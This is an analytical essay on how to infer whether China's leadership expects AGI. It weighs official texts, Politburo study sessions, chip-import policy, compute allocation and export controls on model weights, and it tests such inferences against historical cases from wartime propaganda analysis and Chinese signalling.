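At the January meeting, Li was collecting opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report. The final report, released in March, promoted AI Plus, which had already appeared in the previous year's report, and the wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. In ChinaTalk's invented debate, the Skeptic concludes that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li to pursue AGI, he failed. That conclusion is premature because nobody outside the room knows what Liang asked for, and he may have spent his time complaining about chips. Officials had also presumably written most of the report before the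 meeting, since it was due only about six weeks later.

The February symposium was about private business in general. The six executives Xinhua named as speakers came from Huawei, BYD, Xiaomi, the agricultural group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor and the robot maker Unitree. Liang attended but was not one of them. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that hardware companies also had the best seats. The Believer replies that Huawei designs China's AI chips. The policy that followed most directly was a law to promote the private economy, which the legislature passed on 30 April. That fits the Skeptic's explanation that Xi wanted to show the crackdown on technology companies was over.

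A premier's favour may also be temporary. Li Keqiang, Li Qiang's predecessor, invited Jack Ma to symposia in 2013, years before regulators acted against Alibaba. Chan notes that Yan Junjie met Li Qiang in early 2026, a few weeks after Yan's company, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong. Premiers seem to invite founders who are in the news.

These meetings weaken one explanation for why AGI rarely appears in official texts, that nobody has made the case for it to China's leaders. Since early 2025, those leaders have had at least the opportunity to hear that case from someone who believes it.

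### Judging the leaders by their lecturers

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, the two scientists who lectured the Politburo on AI. So scientists who advise the leadership are not clearly better evidence than founders, even though the Party chooses them.

The anonymous ChinaTalk contributor who wrote about the 2025 session thinks Xi has picked cautious advisers. Gao co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI, and Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology has caused disasters before. The contributor also cites Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk and received a letter of praise from Xi. The contributor considers Xi's experts closer to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear that AI could threaten humanity, than to Yann LeCun, who dismisses such fears.

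Gao's paper appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it can't be the reason the Party chose him. In a February 2025 People's Daily article, which ChinaTalk's Believer cites as proof of a race, he also described AI as moving from "weak" to "strong" and called it a commanding height in competition between great powers. An analyst could therefore use Gao to show that Xi listens to people who fear AGI or to people who want to win the race to build it. Gao may well hold both views, but we can't tell from either text what he told the Politburo.

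In DigiChina's discussion of the session, Helen Toner drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of Zheng. She took his background in older branches of AI as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer ones.

Zheng's long career can support several such readings. Since at least 2016 he has said that AI's three great challenges are to learn without teachers, to understand the world as people do, and to acquire self-awareness and emotions. Someone who wanted to show that Xi favours ambitious research could quote the last of these, though it fits poorly with the description of Zheng as a Chinese Hinton. The ChinaTalk contributor also matches Zheng's work to surveillance, industrial robots and the training of young scientists, all of which Beijing cares about. With so many possible matches, finding one is weak evidence of what Xi believes.

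Toner's inference has a different weakness. Almost any Chinese academician as senior as Zheng built his reputation before large language models existed, so the Politburo could have been very interested in them and still have invited someone like him. Her inference would be much stronger if the Party had passed over an equally senior specialist in the newer methods, but nobody outside the Party knows who else it considered.

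Party functionaries select the lecturers and rehearse them, so the choice of these men mostly shows whom officials trusted to deliver an approved message. The ChinaTalk contributor instead calls them Xi's "hand-chosen" experts.

### Whether Xi is an "AI doomer"

In August 2024 The Economist asked in a headline whether Xi was an "AI doomer", someone who fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. It described a split in the Chinese elite between Yao and several other prominent scientists, who were warning of existential danger, and many security officials and economic planners, who thought falling behind America was the greater risk. To find out where Xi stood, it relied on his letter to Yao in June 2024, the decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July, and a study guide to that decision for Party officials.

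The letter is the weakest evidence of the three. Xi was replying to Yao, who had written to him after twenty years of teaching at Tsinghua. In the version that state media published, Xi praised Yao for training talented students and encouraged him to contribute to China's scientific self-reliance, but did not discuss the dangers of AI. Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and gave up a career in America to teach in Beijing, so Xi had good reason to honour him whatever either man thought about existential risk.

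The Third Plenum's call for a system to oversee AI safety is much more authoritative, but it is one short item in a decision covering all of economic and social reform. The study guide is more informative. According to The Economist, it told officials to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, and Xi had reportedly edited it. But it was written to explain the Plenum's decision, so it is not independent evidence of concern. Nearly a year later, the ChinaTalk contributor wrote that the Plenum's promise had produced little of substance beyond a new safety association, which seemed to exist mainly for talking to foreigners.

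The evidence that Xi is worried has become stronger since then. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that his July 2026 speech in Shanghai was his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. He had given a similar warning in January, at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. The January remark is important because he made it to colleagues, whereas in Shanghai he was trying to impress foreign governments. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group adds that Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the speech.

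Arcesati is still not convinced that China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. She points to an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before Xi spoke, which treats human control as a matter of preserving people's judgement and power. A leader could want that without thinking that a superintelligence might kill everyone. Lu suggests another motive: Chinese models are now close to the frontier, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' fears.

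"Doomer" is therefore too strong a word for what Xi has said. He appears to want people to stay in control of AI and to think they might lose that control. The official texts don't show how likely he considers a loss of control or how soon he expects it. Worry about control hasn't stopped him from pushing for faster development, so even a clear statement of fear would not show that he wanted to slow down.

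### Rules for quoting founders and scientists

When quoting a founder, an analyst should include the question the founder was answering and enough of the surrounding passage to show what he was arguing for. Translators often drop the short phrases that show whose opinion is being given, such as Wu's "in the industry's view".

Analysts should state the speaker's interest next to the quotation so that readers can take it into account. A remark that goes against that interest deserves extra weight, though one that serves it may still be true.

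It is best to choose the speakers before reading what they said, because a search for "AGI" in Chinese interviews finds only people who use the term. A fairer method is to list the heads of, say, the ten largest Chinese developers and report what each has said about AGI, noting who doubts it and who never mentions it.

Even a perfect survey of founders would be evidence only of what founders think. To infer the leadership's views from theirs, an analyst needs evidence that leaders took up their ideas, as with any low-ranking text, and a photograph with Xi isn't enough. Without that evidence, Wu's speech supports little more than the conclusion that the head of a company selling computing power told his customers that the industry considers AGI certain, and that he expected Beijing to let him say so.

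## Checking words against spending, chips and regulation

Drafters give up almost nothing by including a general sentence about AI in a readout, so leaders with very different expectations could approve the same one. Leaders do give something up when they import chips, take over data centres or stop companies from giving away their best products, and they usually do so only for something they value. Their actions can therefore help distinguish between beliefs that are consistent with the same text.

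Spending often fails to show what leaders believe, because an expensive act can fit every hypothesis. The $47 billion third round of the state's chip fund, which comes up in ChinaTalk's invented debate, could reflect fear of American export controls as easily as belief in AGI. Conduct is most useful as evidence when leaders who expect AGI soon would act differently from those who don't, and no other motive explains the choice equally well.

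Chan, whose reading of the official texts has some gaps, also proposed three tests of Beijing's conduct in February 2026. He argued that if Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, centralise computing power and move companies away from open models. He saw none of these signs and advised readers to take notice if that changed. Most of the relevant events happened after he wrote.

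### Nvidia's H200 chips

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but no Chinese chip yet matches it for training AI models. Donald Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, who soon ordered more than two million. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing approved imports of several hundred thousand, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

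An analyst who recorded that approval as a policy change would have been too hasty, because Nvidia had still delivered nothing by May. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that buyers with American permission had pulled back after guidance from their own government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries, which came in August under import licences that officials granted case by case. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

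The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). AsiaOne's prices imply that an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan a year ago, or roughly $35,000 a chip. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 140,000 chips. Earlier sales or sales through intermediaries may explain the difference, but the size of the stockpile is uncertain. It is better established that Beijing was admitting far fewer chips than companies wanted, since several reports over the year agree on this.

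If China's leaders expected AGI within two or three years, they would have strong reason to take the chips at once, because Chinese factories could not replace them in time. They could make Chinese companies wait and buy from Huawei with less risk if they expected AGI much later, or never. Beijing's choice is therefore evidence that they do not expect AGI very soon. It is much weaker evidence about whether they expect AGI in the 2030s, since a country preparing for a long contest would also want its own chip industry.

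Other motives could produce the same choice. Beijing has discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they can import foreign ones, which is ordinary industrial policy. Officials also reportedly worry that the foreign chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they have to pass through the United States first. A supply that depends on Washington's permission can also be cut off. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

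Gary Marcus, a critic of the idea that more computing power will produce AGI, suggested another explanation in the title of *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?* But Beijing could have adopted its import policy without reaching that conclusion. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes the Chinese argument for buying H200s, which is that the shortage of advanced computing power is the greatest barrier to the country's AI. The argument against buying them is based on autonomy. People on both sides can think chips matter enormously but disagree about whose to use.

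Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing was 30 per cent likely to hold back chip imports if its leaders expect transformative AI soon, and 60 per cent likely if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so an analyst who began with a 20 per cent probability that the leaders expect it soon should lower that to 11 per cent. That is a bigger change than a readout's silence about AGI could justify.

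But holding chips at the border is a smaller sacrifice if companies can use them elsewhere. James reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese firms also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and may have smuggled ones too. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, which suggest that they were trained on banned Blackwell chips. If these other routes raise the first probability from 30 to 45 per cent, the estimate falls only to 16 per cent.

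On 16 November Washington issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad, which Tencent's president said "sets everyone back in China". New chip imports no longer depend on Beijing alone, so a low figure for 2027 would show little about its beliefs. Whether Beijing accepts the chips already in Hong Kong is a better test, because refusing them will do it more harm as its companies lose access to foreign data centres.

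### Centralised computing

China is building a "Nationwide Integrated Compute Network". Chan, who was looking for signs of centralisation, cites a commentary by Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, that presents the network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, many of them in inland provinces. Though the network's name suggests centralisation, in February Chan saw no sign that the state was taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent.

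The reports on H200s suggest that this was still true in November. Officials let several companies have about 10,000 chips each instead of putting them all in one cluster. In October the commerce ministry also proposed automatic licences for technology that Chinese companies need to build and run their own computing centres abroad. A government gathering every good chip for a national project would be unlikely to make building abroad easier. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* presents full nationalisation of Chinese AI as one of three future scenarios.

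The fact that China's government has not taken over companies' chips is only modest evidence that its leaders don't expect AGI soon. Leaders who expected it might pool chips, because the largest training runs need many of them in one place, while leaders with more ordinary aims would leave them with the companies that serve customers. But many American officials who talk about a race to AGI are content to let private companies run it, and China's leaders could reasonably think that DeepSeek would use its chips better than a ministry would. Centralisation would also be ambiguous, since the government might connect data centres just because they are underused. Taking chips from profitable services and giving them to one or two frontier projects would be clearer evidence that leaders expect AGI soon.

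### Open release of models

The evidence on Chan's third test, which concerns open models, has changed the most. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Chan reasoned that if Beijing were racing to AGI, it would want Chinese companies to keep their weights secret. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to concern about American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos.

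Ten days later Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi's next point was about risk, security and control, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with these concerns. At the same conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

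On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Companies must register such exports immediately, although the controls themselves were still a draft in mid-November. A large model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if it passed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the parameter threshold with a condition about training on sensitive data. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) treats the two as separate grounds for control, which makes the draft broader.

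Few existing Chinese models would meet the thresholds for training and size. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, and that four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test could cover many more, because ranking high on one narrow measure might be enough. The 10²⁶ figure also appears in a 2023 American executive order, and the ministry says it consulted international practice, so the number isn't reliable evidence of where Chinese officials think AI becomes dangerous.

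The draft places few limits on the open release of models. It excludes technology that is already public, and a spokesperson promised in the commerce ministry's published answers that open-source releases would get automatic licences, approved more or less on application. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

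So Beijing has given itself a way to close Chinese models and has not yet used it. A leadership that expected AGI soon and thought it decisive would want this power. But a government protecting valuable technology from foreign competitors would want it too, and the same announcement covers solar cells and gene therapies, other fields in which Chinese companies have become strong. The ministry mostly cites the risk of cyberattacks. It names AI that writes malicious code by itself, and warns that terrorists or other hostile groups might obtain such tools.

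The spokesperson also said that the controls would keep AI always under human control, and referred to its inherent and secondary risks. Both expressions come from Xi's July speech. Their use in explaining a regulation shows that officials are attaching his words to actual rules, which a speech to foreigners could not show. The ministry's example is misuse by people, so the explanation doesn't show that the ministry fears a superintelligence.

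Chan's test itself also has a problem. A country that is behind may gain from openness even if its leaders expect AGI, because foreign developers improve its models and cheap alternatives reduce its rivals' income. It would have more reason to close its models once it was ahead. Companies can also close models for business reasons, as Alibaba apparently did with its best one in the spring. Graham Webster argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that a government limit on open models would reveal something about what worries officials. That seems right, but the worry could be hackers, lost profits or AGI, and an analyst would need the details of the limit to tell which.

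### Programmes, targets and licences

After the Politburo mentioned general AI in April 2023, the industry ministry included it in a call for projects alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate says the general AI projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, about 1 per cent the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building. The ministry seems to have been placing small bets on several fashionable technologies, which is very hard to reconcile with a crash programme.

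It is still only one call by one ministry. The figure also comes from a character trying to win an argument, so an analyst should check it against the ministry's notice before relying on it. If 1,024 was the minimum for entry, for example, it would show little about the scale Beijing hoped for.

The Bank of China's programme has the opposite problem, because its headline figure is huge. In January 2025 the state-owned commercial lender announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year. Its chairman called large models a pillar of national security. ChinaTalk's Believer takes the sum as proof of commitment and notes that the chairman prioritised computing centres in eight designated hubs.

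The trillion yuan covers much more than frontier research. It also covers chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft). The money comes as equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The bank expects a loan to a robot factory to be repaid, and it might have lent the money anyway, so adding the loan to a total for "AI" makes the commitment look larger than it is. A bank that wanted to follow AI Plus and earn interest would lend in much the same way. The programme is therefore good evidence that the state wants AI to have plenty of credit, but almost no evidence of what it believes about AGI.

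The AI Plus targets of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 are hardly better evidence of what leaders believe about AGI. Leaders who expected AGI soon might want the economy ready for it, and leaders who saw AI as a better kind of software would want adoption for its own sake. The targets are more informative when chips are short, because chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training the next model. Beijing has accepted that trade-off, though revenue from customers also pays for research. Global Times (2026) reported that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI and that over 600 million people used generative AI, but neither figure measures progress towards the targets, because each counts something different.

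Chatbot licensing shows that the government is willing to delay companies for the sake of control. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. This delay is weak evidence for the Skeptic's conclusion that China is not racing, because the licence governed only what the public could use, and Baidu could go on training models while it waited. A leadership that expected AGI soon might censor chatbots just as strictly, particularly if it feared what they would say about the Party. A rule requiring companies to seek permission before a large training run would be much better evidence, because it would slow the research itself.

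### Scarcity or disbelief

The main objection to all these comparisons is that China may lack the means to act on what its leaders believe. Founders have complained about chip shortages for years, and the Believer argues that companies would build the giant clusters if they had enough chips. Low spending on frontier AI would then reflect American export controls, and an analyst who took it for indifference would be seriously mistaken.

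The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small and often underused sites. This is a fair point, but it treats chips as interchangeable, and a large training run needs chips that exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's connections are over ten times faster than the standard one on Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei's newer custom network has less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth. Some of the scattering may therefore be due to a technical problem that Beijing couldn't solve quickly, however strongly its leaders believed in transformative AI.

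How a government allocates its chips is better evidence of what its leaders expect from AI than how many it has. A state that put 80,000 of its 100,000 good chips into one training run would be acting as if it expected a great deal from the result. A state that put 50,000 of its million good chips into such a run would not, although it could well end up with a comparable model. The same reasoning applies to how a government allocates scientists and electricity.

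On this measure the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Giving several companies about 10,000 H200s each suggests that there is no single overriding project. But in July officials reportedly told companies to use the H200s they could buy for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models), which would protect frontier research from the demands of AI Plus. This raises the estimate only slightly, because an engineer would recommend the same split: the H200's advantage is greatest in training.

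The objection is weakest where Beijing turned down chips it could have had. Scarcity can't explain why customs officers stopped H200s at the border in January, or why companies with American permission to buy were still waiting in the summer. AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, although companies had ordered more than two million. The leadership, or officials acting for it, put something else ahead of the fastest possible progress in training. This is the best evidence from conduct that China's leaders did not expect AGI within a couple of years.

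### Changes to watch

Secret military work limits all these tests. The armed forces could obtain chips through their own suppliers or through smugglers, and they would never release a model for public download. A cluster of a few thousand chips could sit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. A very large cluster would be harder to hide because it needs so much electricity, but outsiders who found the building still might not learn its purpose.

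The table shows which way each change should move an estimate that the leadership expects transformative AI soon.

| Observable change | Effect on the estimate | Other explanation to rule out | Limit from secret military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing quickly admits the H200s in Hong Kong, with no quota for Chinese chips | Up a little | Domestic chip production has fallen short, or Beijing has made a trade deal | The military may already have chips from other sources |
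| The state takes chips from commercial services for one or two frontier training projects | Up a lot | Preparation for a wider conflict | A secret project could use state data centres without disturbing companies |
| The commerce ministry refuses licences for open release of the best models | Up a little | Fear of cyberattacks, or protection of valuable technology | Military models would never appear in the licensing system |
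| Ministries budget for machines replacing most office work by a stated year | Up a lot | Ordinary unemployment | Small, because the effects would reach the whole economy |
| Beijing still refuses the H200s after its companies lose access to chips abroad | Down | Fear of hidden vulnerabilities | Refusing chips to companies shows little about military supply |
| Better Chinese chips arrive and go mainly to AI Plus applications | Down | Companies need revenue to pay for later research | The military could receive its share first |
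| Open release continues after Chinese models take a clear lead | Down a little, and more for the belief that AGI would be decisive | Beijing wants foreign users to depend on Chinese models | The best models might be military ones that nobody outside has seen |

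## How accurate such inferences have proved

Analysts can score an inference from official texts only if they have a record of it from before the answer was known and later evidence of what the leaders were thinking or doing. They seldom have both. The biggest exception is the American effort to analyze Nazi propaganda during the Second World War, because Germany lost and the Allies captured its files.

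### Nazi propaganda and the captured files

From 1941, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission monitored Axis radio and tried to infer what enemy leaders expected and intended. In the 1950s Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND, compared the unit's inferences about Germany with German wartime documents. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) addresses the hardest version of the task, predicting what an opponent will do next. George's book *Propaganda Analysis* followed in 1959.

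George confirmed many of the inferences, but a success rate calculated this way covers only the inferences that someone could score, and those are not a random sample. Vague inferences tend to drop out of the count, because German files could be used to refute a claim that Berlin expected an attack within two months but hardly a claim that Berlin seemed uneasy. According to the review published by CIA, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, George cautiously concluded that the method could be a diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference and that analysts could still improve it.

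Counting words contributed little to the unit's results. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* says the analysts began by classifying and counting, then found that they could recognise patterns without doing either. Harold Lasswell, who ran a parallel project at the Library of Congress, had more elaborate counting methods, but they oversimplified the material and were too slow for people with tight deadlines.

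The analysts usually reasoned backwards from the broadcasts. They noticed something unusual, asked what propaganda strategy would explain it, and then asked what the leaders must expect if they had chosen that strategy. If each of these three steps is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the final inference is right only about half the time.

British analysts reasoned this way about Germany's secret weapons. In 1943 German propagandists began promising the public retaliation against Britain. The analysts assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in Germany's power, because he would lose their trust when nothing happened, so they concluded that a new weapon existed. They also assumed that he would not make the promise more than about three months before he could keep it, and so estimated that the Germans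 expected to use the weapon in early 1944.

The first V-1 flying bombs hit England in June 1944, later than the analysts had predicted. The Germans had planned to start earlier, but Allied aircraft bombed the launch sites in the meantime. So the analysts were roughly right about what German leaders expected, although scoring them only on the date of the attack would count them as wrong.

The American unit did worse than the British on the V-weapons and on the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. Nobody had briefed the Americans to look for signs that Germany was worried about North Africa, so they kept looking for German views of an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Readers of Chinese texts about AI face the opposite danger, because they have had years of briefing on AGI and are likely to find signs of it in passages about something else.

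The wartime analysts' success with the V-weapons is also hard to repeat for AGI. Goebbels knew of a real weapon with a production schedule, and he had a frightened public to reassure. Xi has no delivery date for AGI and has made no promise about it that the public could hold him to. The analysts had hours of new broadcasts every day, whereas the Politburo has held two study sessions on AI in eight years.

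Some intelligence officers doubted the method even when it had plenty of material. *Propanal* (Terrazas 2021), a history of American propaganda analysis, describes how the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence accepted conclusions about the direction of propaganda but called any further inference "dangerous" and "hazardous". A RAND study instead recommended that propaganda analysts work separately from political analysts, so that their findings would be independent evidence. That independence is useful, but the North Africa case shows that analysts who work separately may not know which question to ask.

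### China's warnings over Korea

In late September 1950, as American-led forces drove the North Korean army out of the South, Premier Zhou Enlai said publicly that the Chinese people would not stand by while imperialists invaded their neighbours. In the early hours of 3 October he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The message soon reached Washington, where senior officials discounted it, partly because they thought Panikkar too sympathetic to Beijing.

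American troops crossed the 38th parallel within a week. On 12 October, the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable in 1950 unless the Soviet Union chose global war. Chinese troops began entering Korea in large numbers a week later.

The officials had good reason to take the warning more seriously. It came from Zhou, the premier, who named the exact act that would bring China into the war and repeated in private what he had already implied in public. Doubts about Panikkar, the messenger, should have mattered less because he had no part in Zhou's public speech.

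An analyst who took Zhou's warning as proof of a settled decision would have correctly predicted that China would enter the war, but would have been wrong to think the Politburo had already decided to. On 2 October Mao drafted a telegram promising Stalin troops, but the message Stalin received through the Soviet ambassador was that China would not send any for the time being, because many of Mao's colleagues urged caution. The leaders argued for days and hesitated again after Mao had ordered the troops in.

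Once the Chinese were in Korea, American propaganda analysts estimated their numbers more accurately than other intelligence offices did. Terrazas reports that on 1 November the analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese soldiers had entered the war, while other offices were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The true number was well above 100,000.

The accuracy of these inferences depended on the kind of action involved. A government about to fight a major war has to prepare its people for casualties and shortages, and it can't do that in secret. An AGI project, like China's early nuclear programme, would not need the whole population's support.

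### Threats after Korea

Later Chinese warnings have often come before the use of force. In an editorial of 25 December 1978, People's Daily warned Vietnam that China's forbearance had limits, and Chinese troops invaded less than eight weeks later. Godwin and Miller studied crises from 1961 to 2004 and found that Beijing still relied on this kind of signalling.

A collection of crises is better for measuring how often a warning came before force than how often force followed a warning, and the two rates can differ greatly. In an invented example, China issues 25 serious warnings and uses force five times, each time after one of those warnings. The first rate is then 100%, but the second is only 20%.

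The other 20 warnings were not necessarily all bluffs, since some may have deterred the action they warned against. In the mid-1960s Beijing warned Washington not to invade North Vietnam. The United States bombed the North but never invaded, and nobody can observe what China would have done if it had. An analyst therefore can't score that warning as a hit or a false alarm.

When Nancy Pelosi flew to Taiwan in August 2022, a source's rank was a good guide to how China would respond. The Foreign Ministry had said that the military would not sit idly by, and China held large exercises and fired missiles over the island. China did not act on the commentator Hu Xijin's more violent talk of stopping her plane. But the ministry's wording was vague enough to fit anything from exercises to a blockade.

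### An index built from People's Daily

The economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong tried to remove the analyst's judgement from the first stage of the work. Their Policy Change Index, published in 2018, uses the front page of People's Daily as a record of what the Party considers important.

Chan and Zhong take five years of the newspaper's articles and train a neural network to tell from an article's text whether it appeared on the front page. They test the network on other articles from the same five years, then on articles from the following quarter. If it does about equally well on both, the editors are still choosing front-page stories in the same way. If it does noticeably worse on the new quarter, the editors' priorities have changed. The index is the difference in the network's performance between the two tests. Chan and Zhong then move the five-year window forward by a quarter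 and repeat the process.

The method has clear advantages over reading because it treats every quarter from 1951 alike and nobody has to decide in advance which phrases matter. The two economists could also compare its peaks with known turning points, such as the start of market reforms in the late 1970s.

False alarms are harder to assess, because something important happens in China almost every quarter, and a researcher who knows the history can usually find an event to match a peak. Major changes are also rare, so even an index that catches most of them can raise more false alarms than true ones. The original index covers about 270 quarters. If ten of those came just before a major change, and the index flagged eight of the ten and 5 per cent of the other 260, it would raise 21 alarms, of which 13 would be false.

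A peak also doesn't show what has changed, so someone has to read the articles that the network misclassified. If AI moved onto the front page, the index might register it, but the articles could all be about its use in factories. The index measures priorities and wasn't designed to measure beliefs.

Newer language models can read the articles and suggest what has changed, but they are hard to test on past events. Their training data include histories of China, so a model that "predicts" the reforms from 1978 newspapers may be drawing on those histories. A fair test has to use texts and outcomes from after the model's training ended, which leaves very few major changes to test it on.

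### What followed the study sessions

The Politburo's October 2019 study session on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind bitcoin, is a useful test because investors bet on its meaning. Xi called for faster development of the technology, and within about a day the price of bitcoin jumped from around $7,500 to more than $10,000.

Investors who expected official support for blockchain after the Politburo's 2019 study session on the technology were right. The Five-Year Plan of March 2021 listed blockchain among the key digital industries, and the industry ministry issued guidance on it that summer. The expectation that Beijing would also welcome cryptocurrency proved badly wrong. In 2021 the authorities closed down bitcoin mining and declared cryptocurrency transactions illegal. People's Daily had cautioned within days of the session that blockchain innovation was not the same as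 speculating in virtual currency.

When Xi endorsed the technology, investors assumed that he had also endorsed the ambition foreigners most associated with it. People make a similar mistake about AI when they infer support for AGI from a call for AI to develop faster, which is poor evidence of it.

The first session on AI, in October 2018, also came before official actions that fit what Xi had told the Politburo. In March 2019 a Party commission that Xi chairs approved guidance on combining AI with the real economy. Beijing became the first of a series of AI pilot zones that year, and in June an expert committee under the science ministry published principles for responsible AI.

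It also fits the State Council's 2017 plan, which had already called for applications, pilot projects and ethical rules. An analyst who had read the plan and ignored the session would have made much the same predictions. The same is true of blockchain, which a national plan had mentioned in 2016. To show that sessions predict action, one would have to find policies that came sooner or went further than earlier plans implied.

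China also issues important policies without a Politburo study session. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI, the country's main regulatory response to ChatGPT, and they took effect that August. The Politburo had not held a study session on AI for more than four years, so an analyst who waited for one would have missed the rules.

### The AI law

In June 2023 the State Council published a legislative plan that listed a draft AI law, and many foreign readers expected one soon. The 2024 plan listed it again, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's healthy development. By the end of 2025 no draft had reached the legislature.

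Readers could have seen some warning of this in the plan's wording. It separated bills that the State Council would submit (提请) from those it was preparing to submit (预备提请), and the AI law was in the second group. A reader who noticed the two extra characters should have given the law a much lower chance of appearing within a year.

Analysts who expected China to regulate AI were right, but they were wrong to assume that it would do so through a single comprehensive law. The government instead issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Analysts can use a text to predict the direction of policy well and still misjudge its form and timing.

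### Two forecasts from April 2025

After the second study session on AI, Scott Singer wrote for DigiChina that Xi's directives signalled "imminent regulatory action". In the same forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou thought the speech might be meant to speed up safety rules, but added that the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans, so it was unclear whether Xi's remarks would make the agencies move much faster.

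Singer didn't say what kind of action he expected or by when, so his score depends on the terms that a reader supplies.

| Date | Measure | Does it support Singer? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | The internet regulator announces a three-month campaign against misuse of AI | Yes on speed, but this was enforcement, and officials had probably prepared it earlier |
| 1 September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect | No, because the government had issued them in March |
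| September 2025 | A second version of the national AI safety governance framework appears | Only partly, because it is not binding and updates a 2024 text |
| 28 October 2025 | The legislature amends the Cybersecurity Law and adds an article on AI | Yes, though six months later and in general terms |

The amended law is the best evidence for Singer. Its new article calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI's risks, which is close to what Xi had told the Politburo. But the article mostly states the government's intentions and places few new duties on companies. The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 went further, and officials used Xi's language about human control to explain them. They came almost 18 months after the session, which is too late to count as imminent.

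Singer was therefore right that more regulation was coming, but "imminent" was too strong unless it included a campaign already in preparation. The first measures to arrive fit Wagner and Zhou's view better, since most were under way before Xi spoke. Their remark was also much safer, because they said only that the effect was unclear, and almost nothing that happened afterwards could have proved them wrong.

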